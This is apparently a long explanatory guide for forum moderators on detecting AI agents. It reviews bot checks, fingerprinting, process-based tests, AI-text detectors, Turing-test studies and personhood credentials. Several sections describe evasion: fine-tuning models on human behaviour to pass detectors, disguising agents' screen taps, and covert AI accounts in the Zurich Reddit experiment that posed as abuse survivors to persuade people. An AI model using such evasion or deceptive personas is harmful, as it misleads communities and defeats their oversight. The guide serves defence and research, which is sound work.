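An invisible check saves members time by collecting more data about them. According to Rijo, Resemble's detector collects pointer movements, typing rhythm, language, time zone, screen size and graphics hardware, along with the page's address and title. On a health forum, a thread's title can reveal a diagnosis. All scoring happens on the company's servers.

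A fingerprint can also link visits a member wanted to keep separate, such as those from a pseudonymous account and from one in her own name. Gundelach and colleagues tracked eight categories of fingerprinting, including fonts, graphics and sound, and found that Cloudflare's scripts used all eight on the sites that blocked even browsers with a visible window. The purpose may be security, but the member has to trust the vendor not to use the data for anything else.

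A forum can avoid sending data to an outside company by running the check itself. Cap (2026), a free program that runs on the operator's own server, combines proof of work with browser tests. The forum still has to decide how long to keep the data.

### Who is likely to be misjudged

People who use privacy tools often look like bots because they delete or alter the signals that a check expects. For example, someone who clears her cookies every day looks like a new visitor each day. The penalty depends on the product and the tool. In Cap's demonstration, users with an extension that interferes with image fingerprinting get a harder puzzle, but the privacy-focused browsers Brave and LibreWolf pass normally.

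One person's abuse can damage the reputation of an IP address that hundreds of others share. This can affect students in a hall of residence, library visitors and customers of the same VPN, a service that routes many people's traffic through common addresses.

Assistive software changes the pointer and typing events. Many blind members navigate by keyboard and never move a pointer, and dictation software can enter a whole sentence at once. A detector trained on mouse users may classify both as automation. *Broken Gates* and the published results from Roundtable's first benchmark and Resemble's test do not include error rates for these groups.

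Visitors blocked by a low score may not know what went wrong. Someone who fails a puzzle can see that they failed, but these visitors may see only "submission failed", according to *reCAPTCHA v3 Score Always 0.1?*, an article by rCAPTCHA, a rival vendor. A forum should tell them that an automatic check stopped them and offer another way in, such as emailing a moderator.

### What to ask a vendor

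Before paying for an invisible check, an operator should ask the vendor to show:

- how many people it tested, how many it flagged and at what threshold, with separate figures for users of privacy tools, shared networks and assistive software;
- detection rates for simple scripts, agents in new browsers, agents in their owners' browsers and disguised agents, each with the number of runs and the date;
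- who ran the tests, and whether an outsider can repeat them;
- which data leaves the visitor's browser, how long the vendor keeps it and whether it combines data from different sites;
- what a wrongly flagged person sees, and how the forum can overrule the verdict.

The operator can check the false positive rate, the most important of these figures, without the vendor's help. The forum runs the product for a few weeks without blocking anyone, and the moderators count how many of the members they know personally it flags. As in the earlier calculation, ruling out a false positive rate above 0.5% takes about 600 such members with no flags. The product may wrongly flag newcomers more often, especially if it relies on browsing history, so moderators should also contact a random sample of flagged new accounts before they turn on blocking.

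## How people and agents differ in carrying out a task

An agent that works in its owner's browser has the owner's cookies and good reputation, but it still carries out tasks differently from a person. Process features, which record how a task is carried out, separated people from the leading agents of late 2025 fairly well, even on tasks where both scored the same. They worked much less well at separating people from models trained on records of people doing the same task.

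### Same answer, different route

A schoolchild and a calculator can both answer that 7 × 8 is 56, but the child takes longer than for 2 × 2 and, when wrong, tends to say 54 or 63, while the calculator shows neither pattern. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) call two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same answers, and strongly equivalent if they also reach those answers in the same way. A test that checks only answers can't tell weakly equivalent systems apart.

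In an image-grid CAPTCHA, the answer might be the set of squares that contain a traffic light. The route to that answer includes the order of the visitor's clicks, how often their path changes direction, and whether the visitor selects too many squares. One visitor may work along the rows while another starts with the most obvious light and jumps around, and both can pass. Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* reports that people and agents running Claude, GPT and Gemini solved such grids about equally well but differed significantly on all three features.

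The Iowa Gambling Task, a standard experiment on decisions under risk, gives researchers more to measure, including how a player's choices change during the task. The player repeatedly draws a card from one of four decks, two of which are safer than the others, and each card wins or loses money. Suppose two players each draw 100 cards, 60 of them from the safer decks. The first player draws 20 of those in the first half and 40 in the second, so her share of safe cards rises from 40% to 80% and her learning slope is 0.4. The other draws 30 in each half, so the share stays at 60% and the slope is zero.

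Other features of the same game include how often a player stays with a deck after a win, leaves it after a loss, or repeats the last choice regardless of the result. Another is the entropy of the choices, −Σ p log p, where p is each deck's share of the draws. Entropy is zero when a player draws from only one deck and highest when the player draws equally from all four.

### The Process Turing Test

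In May 2026, Milena Rmus and colleagues tested this idea on 30 tasks and called it the Process Turing Test. The tasks included image grids, the card game, tapping to a rhythm and judging whether a rotated shape was a mirror image. They compared 97 people with 150 runs by agents using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

On 13 of the tasks, the agents scored about as well as people. A classifier using only the scores on these tasks had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, while one using the process features reached 0.88. The first result was almost guaranteed because the scores were so similar, so the second is more informative. An AUC of 0.88 is good for research but modest for use on a forum. If the classifier's outputs for people and agents formed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about half of all agents at a false positive rate of 5%, and about 18% at a rate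 of 0.5%. The study included 97 people, too few to establish a false positive rate as low as 0.5%.

Process and output also overlap more than the name suggests. Many of the listed features are accuracies on part of a task, such as the share of correct answers for shapes rotated by a large angle. An operator could work these out from the answers. They are no less useful for detection, but some of the advantage comes from marking the answers in more detail.

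Some differences between people and agents may come from how the tests were set up. In a visual memory test, people briefly saw coloured squares and, after they disappeared, had to say where one had been. The agents' instructions refer to two images, one showing the squares, so an agent may have been able to look back at them. On several tasks, the agents also reported coordinates as text instead of moving a pointer. Agents using a real web page might behave differently, which could make them easier or harder to detect.

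### Training a model to behave like a person

An opponent can train a model on people's behaviour, so the researchers tried this on three tasks. The first was the Iowa Gambling Task. The second was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which the player has to work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. In the third, the player turns over tiles, with a penalty for doing so, before guessing which of two rows has the higher numbers.

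The researchers used Cohen's d to measure how far each model was from people. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individual runs vary. If people repeat their last choice of deck 40% of the time, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a model that does so 50% of the time is at a distance of 1. They ignored the direction of each difference and averaged the distances over the features of a task, then over the three tasks.

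The ordinary agents were far from people, with average distances of 1.07 for Gemini, 1.36 for GPT-5 and 1.65 for Claude. The distances varied widely between tasks. Claude was 3.32 away on the gambling task but only 0.48 on card sorting, and GPT-5 was 0.27 away on the tiles. A forum that relied on a single task could therefore miss most agents from one company. The tile results need some caution because people were told they would lose points for each tile, but the published prompt for agents doesn't mention this.

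The researchers then tested Centaur, a language model built to predict human behaviour, not to evade detection. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters on more than 10 million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Those experiments included the Iowa Gambling Task, so at least one of the three tasks was not new to Centaur. Its distance from people was 0.44.

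The researchers then fine-tuned models of five sizes, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on one task at a time. They trained one version to imitate individual choices by predicting which card a person would pick next, given the game so far. This reduced the average distance to 0.40.

The other version was again rewarded for predicting people's choices, but it was also penalised for any gap between its process features over a whole run and the human averages. The penalty corrects errors such as switching decks too rarely over a hundred cards, which a model can make even when it predicts single choices quite well. The average distance fell to 0.22.

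The researchers also gave the runs to a classifier that had learned to tell people from ordinary models, and counted how many it took for human:

| Model | Distance from people | Taken for human | Taken for human on withheld features | Taken for human on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini and Claude | 1.07–1.65 | 0–8% | Not given | Not given |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% | 43% | Not given |
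| Trained to imitate choices | 0.40 | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Trained on process features | 0.22 | 66% | 39% | 20% |

For the withheld features, the researchers trained a model on some features of a task and tested it on others. For the new task, they trained it on one game and tested it on another. On the new game, the distance rose to 0.62 after imitation training and 0.66 after training on process features. Both are still below the distances of the ordinary agents, so a little of the training carried over.

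A smaller average distance does not always mean that a model is harder to detect. The largest model trained on process features passed as human in 90.5% of runs, although its distance of 0.40 was the greatest of the five sizes. Cohen's d compares only averages, whereas a classifier can also use how much the runs vary and how features combine. On a measure that compares whole distributions, imitation came closer to people than process training did on the withheld features (0.30 against 0.40, where lower is closer).

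### Hiding the features or changing the task

The results don't fully support the conclusion of Roundtable, where Rmus and at least two of her co-authors work, that the test is robust as long as the model doesn't know how it will be evaluated. Centaur had no access to the classifier or its features, but 44% of its runs still passed. The models trained to imitate choices didn't need to know the features either, and 42% of their runs passed, up from 3–18% before training.

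Hiding what the check measures cuts the share of agents that pass from 66% to 39% when the opponent would otherwise train on those features directly. Changing the task cuts it to 20%, so an operator who has to choose should put more effort into changing the task. If a forum shows every newcomer the same card game, opponents can record people playing it, and those records are enough to imitate them. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted a CAPTCHA to remain secure after its code became public, and a process check with fixed tasks would not meet that standard.

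Agrawal, a co-author of the study, answers in *Proof of Human as a research agenda, not a product feature* that a defence doesn't have to last forever, as long as it makes a forgery cost more than it is worth. Agrawal argues that behaviour is cheap to measure but expensive to forge across millions of sessions. The study makes this look optimistic. All its fine-tuning ran on a single data-centre processor, and each model learned from the runs of about 50 people. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for puzzle solvers, paying 50 people to play for 15 minutes each would cost less than $40, and the trained model could then serve any number of accounts. The operator also has to recruit people for each new task to find out how they behave in it, but gains time because opponents can't start collecting data until the task is live.

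How long that defence lasts depends on whether broad training on many tasks transfers to new ones. The Decoder reports on a large study in which training models as helpful assistants made them less like people, but Centaur stayed closer to people even on tasks outside its training. Others doubt that Centaur has learned anything so general. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, question whether it understands a task's instructions, and Neuroscience News describes their explanation as overfitting, meaning that the model learned answer patterns from its training data. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. If the critics are right, an operator could expose such a model by changing the rules of a familiar game, which would be easier than inventing a new one.

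### Evidence from outside the company

The Process Turing Test was written mostly by people who work for a company that sells this kind of check. The paper reports the attacks that defeated the check, which counts in its favour, but the agents it tested are now about a year old and the people were paid volunteers from a single pool. Paid volunteers try to do the task properly, while someone who wants to ask one question on a forum may click carelessly, and the classifier's data included no one like that.

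In *CogArena*, an independent test of newer models, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four inexpensive models carry out ten psychology experiments in a browser, ten times each. They then checked whether the data showed patterns that people reliably produce. The models reproduced 66% of the testable patterns that reflect a bias or preference, such as wanting to save more lives in a moral dilemma, but only 31% of those that also help performance, such as staying longer at a food source when the next one is far away. Asking about preferences is therefore a poor way to find agents.

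Timing separated agents from people better. People answer easy items faster than hard ones, but the agents showed patterns like this in only 30 of 217 testable cases. The agents also took up to ten times as long as people to respond, mostly because the model had to process a screenshot before each action. Faster hardware would shorten that delay, so slowness alone is a temporary clue. The researchers tested only agents on this platform and compared them with published results for people. The one leading model they tried, GPT-5.6 Sol, came closer to the human patterns than the cheaper models did, but it completed each task only once.

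Response times can also mislead. In 2026 the psychologists Van der Stigchel and colleagues argued from unusual response times that bots might already have entered one of their online studies. Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual times do not imply bots. The group accepted that its markers were insufficient, but showed in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that bots made by prompting alone could carry out three standard experiments. *An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test* describes an agent that went further, producing human-like patterns in a test that measures response times. Psychologists with a full record of every response could not settle whether a person or a bot produced it, so a moderator who sees only a few clicks should not ban anyone for being slow.

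### When the software gives the agent away

A difference in behaviour can come from the software an agent uses rather than from its model. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a common tool for controlling browsers. They could detect the agent because Playwright doesn't produce the stream of small pointer and scroll events that a physical mouse does. They had expected to detect it by a rhythm of pausing, thinking and acting.

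Two features were enough to identify every agent session: the number of pointer events per second, and how often a click landed somewhere the pointer had never travelled to. Detection stayed at 100% even when the agents replayed pointer movements recorded from people. This method works very well against today's agents and needs no puzzle or card game. But it detects a tool, much as the invisible checks responded more to an agent's browser than to its behaviour, and an update to the tool could quickly remove the signal.

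Telling agents from people was also easier here than it would be on a forum, because the people were solving CAPTCHAs while the agents were filling in forms, reading Wikipedia and scrolling. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the task rather than who was doing it. An operator who wants to use these features should first measure them on members and agents doing the same thing, such as writing a reply.

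In the study, a detector trained only on people and simple bots classified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. When it was trained with a separate category for agents, it missed none of those sessions.

A forum can also set an ordinary puzzle and check both the answer and how the visitor reached it. In their harder tests, Song and colleagues accepted a correct answer only if the record of actions supported it, for example if the visitor had moved the pieces and each move was legal. This catches an agent that submits the right answer without doing the task, but not one that does the task in an unusual order.

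### Touch on a phone screen

For *Turing Test on Screen*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected taps, swipes and sensor readings, such as the phone's rotation, from people and five agents using 21 Chinese apps. A person's tap typically lasted between 0.05 and 0.10 seconds, while an agent's lasted almost no time. People's swipes curved and wobbled, but agents' swipes were nearly straight. One agent usually waited 5–10 seconds between actions, and another waited 50–80 seconds.

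The better of two classifiers used 24 measurements of each swipe to tell people from agents with at least 99.5% accuracy in every type of app. In social media apps, a single measurement, how far the swipe strayed from a straight line, gave 99.7% accuracy. These measurements reflect how software moves a virtual finger and reveal little about how a model decides what to do, so the result is closer to that of Choudhary and colleagues than to the Process Turing Test.

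The researchers then disguised the agents' movements and measured again. Simple rules lost the most accuracy, with one based on how long taps last falling from 98% or more to about 61–63%. The better classifier, which combines many measurements, held up well and stayed at 97.7% or higher in every type of app in live runs. This result is more useful to an operator, although the paper presents its disguises as a success. One form of disguise also reduced the agents' success rate at planning trips from 75% to 15%.

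All the recordings came from one model of phone, so accuracy will probably be lower on a forum whose members use hundreds of different devices. Older people contributed only about 5% of the human swipes, and young men about 65%, so the false positive rate for older members, or for anyone with a tremor, is largely unknown. The classifiers used only touch data. Motion sensor readings might help, since a phone in someone's hand moves slightly with every tap, but people who use their phones on a table might then be mistaken for agents.

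Zhu and colleagues also describe what can happen when a platform blocks whatever looks automated. In late 2025, the Chinese company ByteDance released an assistant, built into a phone, that could open other apps and tap through them for the phone's owner. The messaging service WeChat soon began logging owners out, and some banking apps showed them security warnings. According to reports the researchers cite, WeChat's existing fraud controls had reacted to the automated taps, even though the owners had asked for them, and WeChat had not singled out the assistant.

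## Judging an account by what it writes

Communities most often check whether an account is run by a person or an AI by reading its posts. Members, moderators and software all do this. Every forum has posts to check, whereas few can record members' finger movements on a screen. Reading posts takes little effort and needs no cooperation from whoever runs the account, but it produces many false accusations. In one experiment, readers mistook real people for AI 42% of the time.

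How well a judge can assess an account depends heavily on how much writing the judge can see. A single text shows only wording, while a conversation also shows how the writer reacts. With months of posts, the judge can compare them with one another, and looking at several accounts can reveal patterns that don't appear in any one of them.

### One text

Language models write by choosing likely continuations, so much detection software runs a text through a language model, measures how predictable the words are, and treats very predictable text as machine-written. A method called DetectGPT also rewords the passage slightly and measures how far its probability falls. A large fall suggests that a model wrote the passage, because a model's original wording should already be close to the most probable version.

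*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-text detectors on chats from Jones and Bergen's side-by-side Turing test. The commercial detector GPTZero classified 77.4% of the chats correctly when it saw one participant's messages at a time. If its mistakes fell equally on people and machines, it would be 3.4 times as likely to flag an agent as a person. On a forum where 5% of accounts are agents, about 15% of the flagged accounts would then be agents.

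GPTZero's better-known score from the same study, 89.4%, comes from an easier task. The detector was given both of a judge's chats and had to pick the one with the human, but a moderator rarely has a matching human text for comparison. The score is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.89. If the detector's scores for people and agents formed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 0.5% of people would catch about a fifth of the agents. DetectGPT, using a small scoring model, picked the human 46% of the time, no better than guessing.

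Even these scores come from all of a participant's messages in a chat. A one-line reply gives software far less to measure.

### A conversation

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes the test in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was given a character to play. The paper, published in a journal in May 2026, adds a new round of longer chats and analyses how the judges reached their verdicts. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. Questions about the weather or human experiences helped least, probably because models' training data contains so much about both. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the other side to ignore its instructions, but few tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

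Judges most often cited writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%) as reasons for their verdicts. They were more accurate when they relied on how directly the other party handled questions, or noticed that it didn't know something any AI would know.

Most people on a forum read a suspect's conversations with others and never question it themselves. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested how well such readers can judge by showing 500 transcripts of earlier Turing tests to 109 students, 50 transcripts each. The students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original questioners. The students judged the most convincing GPT-4 character to be human 78% of the time, and real people 58% of the time. The two groups of judges came from different populations, so reading instead of asking may not explain the whole gap.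 But the students recognised people and the old chatbot ELIZA about as well as the questioners had, and did worse only on the language models.

The Turing Hotel experiment of March 2026 looks more encouraging. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 AI agents into three-minute chats in rooms of four, then asked everyone which of the others were human. People scored 72%. According to the paper, an answer counted as correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else, which a random guess would do one time in eight.

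The paper's other figures are hard to reconcile with that rule. Only half of the participants whom judges named as human were human, and judges correctly identified 66% of the humans. If these figures count verdicts on individual participants, about 28% of those participants were human, and a judge who called everyone an AI would also have scored 72%. On this reading, the judges called 75% of the agents AI but only 34% of the people, so they had some ability to tell them apart, though much less than the headline figure suggests.

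### Programs as judges

In 1996 the researcher Stuart Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, in which the machine is the judge. Rathi and colleagues quote a definition under which a program passes if it can tell people from machines whenever a human judge can, and fails to whenever a human judge would fail. Watt wanted to know whether a program recognises other minds in the way people do. A moderator would prefer a program that can also tell people from machines when a human judge can't, even though it would fail Watt's test.

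In 2024, GPT-4 read the same 500 transcripts as the students and did worse than they had. It was right 36.4% of the time and mistook most of the real people for machines. By June 2026, on Hager and colleagues' 557 pairs of chats, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly picked the human 77.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 75.9%, compared with 54.6% for the people who had held those chats.

The newer judges had an advantage, however. The chats came from GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and ELIZA, which are all older than the best judges, so those judges may have seen text by these models in training. A small classifier trained on the transcripts also reached 78%, so the chats contain patterns that even a simple program can detect. The results do not show how well any of these judges would recognise a model released this autumn.

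### Why the results differ

Personas explain most of the spread. In Hager and colleagues' data, Opus 4.6 was right 95.8% of the time when the machine had no persona and 59.0% when it had one. GPT-5.5 fell from 93.4% to 57.6% and the human judges from 68.5% to 39.9%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, presumably because a persona changes what a model talks about more than it changes the statistics of its wording. But GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which both language models recognised every time. ELIZA picks its replies by simple rules, so its text lacks the patterns GPTZero detects.

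The agents in the Turing Hotel also had personalities, but they ran on small open models with up to about 20 billion parameters and were bad at blending in. People wrote 5.3 words per message, and the agents wrote more than three times as many. People also made about twice as many spelling mistakes, although one of the four models came close to the human rate. An operator could remove the difference in length with one more instruction, so these cues will identify only agents run by careless operators.

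Longer chats help judges less than one might expect. In the new round of Jones and Bergen's test, chats lasted 15 minutes instead of five, and judges still picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. Both rounds tested Llama 3.1 with the same character. Among paid online participants, judges picked it as the human 65% of the time after five minutes and 56% after 15. With about 150 games in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

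Nobody has isolated the effect of the number of speakers, because the Turing Hotel also used different models and a different share of humans than the one-to-one tests. A group lets a judge compare participants but leaves less time for each. In the Turing Hotel, agents sent about three and a half times as many messages as people, so the judges saw little human writing.

The evidence on whether experience helps judges is mixed. In an earlier public test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), judges who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were more accurate. In the newer studies, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently helped. The students who read transcripts improved over their 50 attempts without being told the answers. Many had switched from looking for formal grammar to looking for slightly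 wrong slang.

Local knowledge may help a little. Undergraduates questioning fellow students could ask about lunch spots on campus and were more accurate than the online participants, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over a real fellow student 69% of the time. Moderators who know their forum's old jokes and feuds have a similar advantage, although an agent can also read about them in the forum's archive.

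### An account over months

No controlled test described here lasted longer than 15 minutes. The best evidence about longer periods comes from an experiment that nobody on the forum had agreed to.

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members (Ho, 2025), people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. They award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran 34 accounts there without disclosing that language models wrote the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the procedure. Models wrote 16 replies to each chosen post, another model ranked them in a tournament, and the winner was posted after a random delay. Some replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. For others, a model first guessed the poster's gender,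 age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

The researchers read each comment before posting it to check that it was harmless, but they still approved a lot that many people would call harmful. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that claimed to be a male rape survivor, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

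The experiment ran for about four months and came to light only because the researchers told the moderators about it on 17 March 2025, after they had finished. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply and told the members on 26 April. In that announcement, *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) said they would have refused permission if asked.

Reddit's automatic spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, while readers apparently exposed none. That figure fits the moderators' list of 13 accounts still active. The filters can use data on how accounts behave across the whole site, but it isn't clear what triggered them, when they acted or how many people's accounts they hide by mistake.

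Some members may have kept suspicions to themselves. The moderators had to explain that Rule 3, one of the forum's comment rules, did not forbid discussing the fake accounts under the announcement. Rules against public accusations protect innocent members, but a forum that has them also needs a private way to report a suspected agent.

A moderator could have learned more from an account's posting history than from any one thread. The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied holds 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. That is about 46 per account, or roughly one every three days, which would not look unusual. But 43% of the comments, or about 20 per account, claimed an identity or a personal experience. A moderator could have read an account's claims side by side and asked whether they could all be true of one person. It is uncertain whether this would have worked, because Jaidka and Ahmed coded each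 comment separately and their counts do not show how often an account contradicted itself. An agent that kept its biography consistent would not be caught this way, and people also invent things about themselves online.

A long posting history is less informative about style. Someone who cites a study in one comment tends to do so in the next, and a detector that misclassifies a member's prose once will probably do so again. Ten flagged posts by one member are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent flags.

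Reddit banned the remaining accounts and threatened legal action. Its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised to coordinate with communities before future studies. The university had initially defended publication, arguing that the project offered important insights at minimal risk. The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), had warned that malicious actors could use such models to manipulate opinion on a large scale.

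The accounts also damaged trust among members who had never encountered one. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell lab that studies online communities. Gilbert asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

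### Accounts acting together

People trying to find coordinated accounts often look for ones that support each other in the same discussion. That would have found almost nothing in r/changemyview, where the accounts posted 1,532 comments across 1,515 threads and so rarely appeared in the same one.

The comments shared a way of arguing. Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label every comment in the archive. It found disagreement or correction in 93% of them, an appeal to outside sources such as laws or research in 75%, and an appeal to personal experience in 65%. Earlier studies of the same forum found that most counter-arguments written by people made no claim to authority, and that those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources.

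Jaidka and Ahmed call this pattern a signature of the covert agents. It can't show that an agent wrote any single comment, because many people also disagree and cite a study. The pattern comes from a comparison with other researchers' samples, and human comments from the same threads might look more like the agents' comments. No one tested whether it could distinguish the 33 accounts from others. An operator could also weaken the pattern by telling the models to vary their approach.

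A distinctive way of arguing can show that a group of accounts is connected even when it is weak evidence about any one of them. Suppose that 1% of people argue in such a way. On the example forum, with its 95,000 human accounts, that is 950 people, and banning them would do great harm. Now suppose that 20 accounts registered in the same week and eight of them argue that way. Chance would produce 0.2 such accounts on average and practically never eight, so something connects them.

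Accounts may also be connected through people, as when a teacher sends a class to the forum or a popular video brings in viewers who all repeat its arguments. To tell the difference, moderators would need other evidence, such as a shared network address or identical gaps between reading and replying. The platform holds most of this evidence. It also has the best chance of noticing a fleet, as the telecom carrier did when its visitors' browsers updated almost all at once.

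### People mistaken for machines

In a test that presents a person and a machine side by side, the judge has to call one of them human, so the results don't give a separate false positive rate. Other tests do, or allow an estimate:

| Judge and material | Agents called AI | People called AI | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an account called AI is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People questioning GPT-4 or a person (Jones and Bergen, 2024) | 46% | 33% | 1.4 | 7% |
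| Students reading transcripts (Rathi and colleagues) | 22% | 42% | 0.5 | 3% |
| GPT-4 reading the same transcripts (Rathi and colleagues) | 29% | 65% | 0.4 | 2% |
| People in group chats (Di Maio and colleagues) | 75% | 34% | 2.2 | 10% |
| GPTZero on one participant's messages (Hager and colleagues) | 77% | 23% | 3.4 | 15% |

(The last column assumes that 5% of accounts are agents. The second and third rows use the most convincing GPT-4 character. The fourth assumes that the published figures count individual verdicts, and the fifth that errors fall equally on people and agents.)

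In the second and third rows, accounts called AI were less likely than average to be AI. The character had been written to match what readers expect of a person. Even in the best row, a moderator who acted on the verdict alone would be wrong more than five times out of six.

Some members will do worse than these averages because their ordinary writing has features that judges associate with machines. People who write in a second language often rely on common words and set phrases, and statistical detectors treat such predictable wording as a sign of a machine. A detector may also flag members who use a model to translate their drafts, or dyslexic members who use one to correct their spelling. Readers who have learned to see typos as human may also mistake careful spellers for machines.

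Human judges may also mistake neurodivergent members for AI agents. An autistic member may write formally, take a question literally or ignore small talk, and judges in Jones and Bergen's test often relied on style and conversational flow. The added risk will vary with the forum and the detector, and it can't be worked out from the averages in the table.

A forum can estimate how often an AI detector wrongly flags its members by testing it on posts from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. People almost certainly wrote those posts, so any flag can be counted as a false positive. A moderator can run the detector on one old post from each of several hundred members, with a separate count for those known to write in a second language. The false positive rate may look lower than it really is if the detector's makers trained it on the same archive, and the test doesn't cover members who now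 edit with AI. But a detector that flags many of these old posts is unfit for use on the forum.

### What a moderator may conclude

Some forums restrict AI-written text. r/changemyview, for example, bans it when the author doesn't disclose it. If a detector with a low measured error rate flags several long posts from an account, a model probably helped write them, but a person may still run the account. Short messages, a reader's hunch or a single flag aren't enough to conclude even that a model helped with the writing.

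Natural-sounding prose doesn't prove that a person runs an account. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones said that people should be "much less confident" that the strangers they meet online are human. A moderator can treat odd writing as a reason to read the account's history, compare it with other recent arrivals, or ask it a planned question. Before imposing any sanction, the moderator should have evidence that doesn't depend on how the member writes, and the member should be able to appeal.

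## Proving that a person stands behind an account

The checks described so far look for signs of a machine, and many of those signs fade as models improve or are trained to behave like people. A forum can instead ask for proof that a person vouches for the account. *Problems*, a page by not.bot, a company that sells such proofs, reports that Reddit's chief executive said in March 2026 that "we do want to know whether you're a person", though not the person's name.

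Getting better at writing or solving puzzles doesn't help an agent forge proof that a person stands behind an account. But this proof doesn't show who is typing, because the verified person may leave an agent to post unattended.

### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a general design that many organisations could run. It relies on their judgement that AI can neither pass as a person offline nor break modern cryptography. The second claim is an assumption, since nobody has proved that the underlying mathematical problems are hard, but online banking depends on it too.

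The process has four steps:

1. An issuer, such as a government or a company, checks that the applicant is a person who has not already received a credential from it. The applicant's phone creates a private key, which stays on the phone, and a matching public key, which the issuer adds to its list.
2. When the holder joins a forum, the phone proves that it has a private key matching some entry on the list, without revealing which entry.
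3. The phone also sends a pseudonym that is specific to the forum. The forum stores it and can refuse a second account with the same pseudonym.
4. The credential expires after a while, or the holder has to show from time to time that it is still theirs.

The second step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You then say whether he swapped them. If you couldn't see a difference, your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers your friend is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. A phone does something similar with mathematics, usually in a single message.

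For the third step, the phone combines its private key k with the site's name, using a function H that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

n = H(k, site)

The proof then shows both that the public key belonging to k is on the issuer's list and that the phone calculated n correctly from the same k. A member whose pseudonym on a gardening forum is 7f3a will get 7f3a again if she tries to open a second account there. On a health forum, the same key might give c209. Neither forum can calculate her key or her pseudonym on the other forum, and the issuer can't link the two pseudonyms even if it pools its records with both forums.

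That protection covers only the credential, so the two forums could still recognise her browser by its fingerprint. The proof also hides her only among the people on the issuer's list, which is poor protection if the list has just 40 villagers. If she enrols at 14:02 and a new member joins the forum at 14:05, the timing may reveal that she is the new member.

The pseudonym makes bans more effective, because a banned member can't return with the same credential. But if the member loses a phone and the replacement credential comes with a new key, the pseudonym changes and the member can rejoin. To prevent that, an issuer has to keep some link between people and their credentials, which reduces privacy. Adler and colleagues discuss partial remedies, such as back-up codes and short expiry periods, but leave the trade-off to each issuer.

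### Four ways to enrol people

An issuer that keeps no record of earlier applicants can't refuse a second application from the same person. If it checks passports, it may only need to record which passport numbers have been used, without recording which credential each person received. An issuer that relies on biometrics has to keep some data that it can compare with every later applicant.

Checking a newcomer against everyone already enrolled is much harder than unlocking a phone, which checks a face against one owner. If 18 million people have enrolled and the system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, each newcomer will match about 18 others. To turn away fewer than 1% of newcomers by mistake, the error rate has to be below about one in 1.8 billion. Irises work better than faces for this because their patterns vary more, even between identical twins.

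| Method | How the issuer prevents a second credential | Main weakness | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris scan on a special device | Compares the iris with all earlier ones | People can't replace their irises if the data leaks | Anyone far from a scanner |
| Government document | Records that somebody has used the document | Forged or stolen documents | About 850 million people without official ID |
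| Face scan on a phone | Compares the face with earlier ones, often along with a document | AI-generated faces and chance matches | People without a suitable phone |
| Vouching by other people | Looks at who has vouched for whom | One person can have several separate circles of friends | Newcomers and isolated people |

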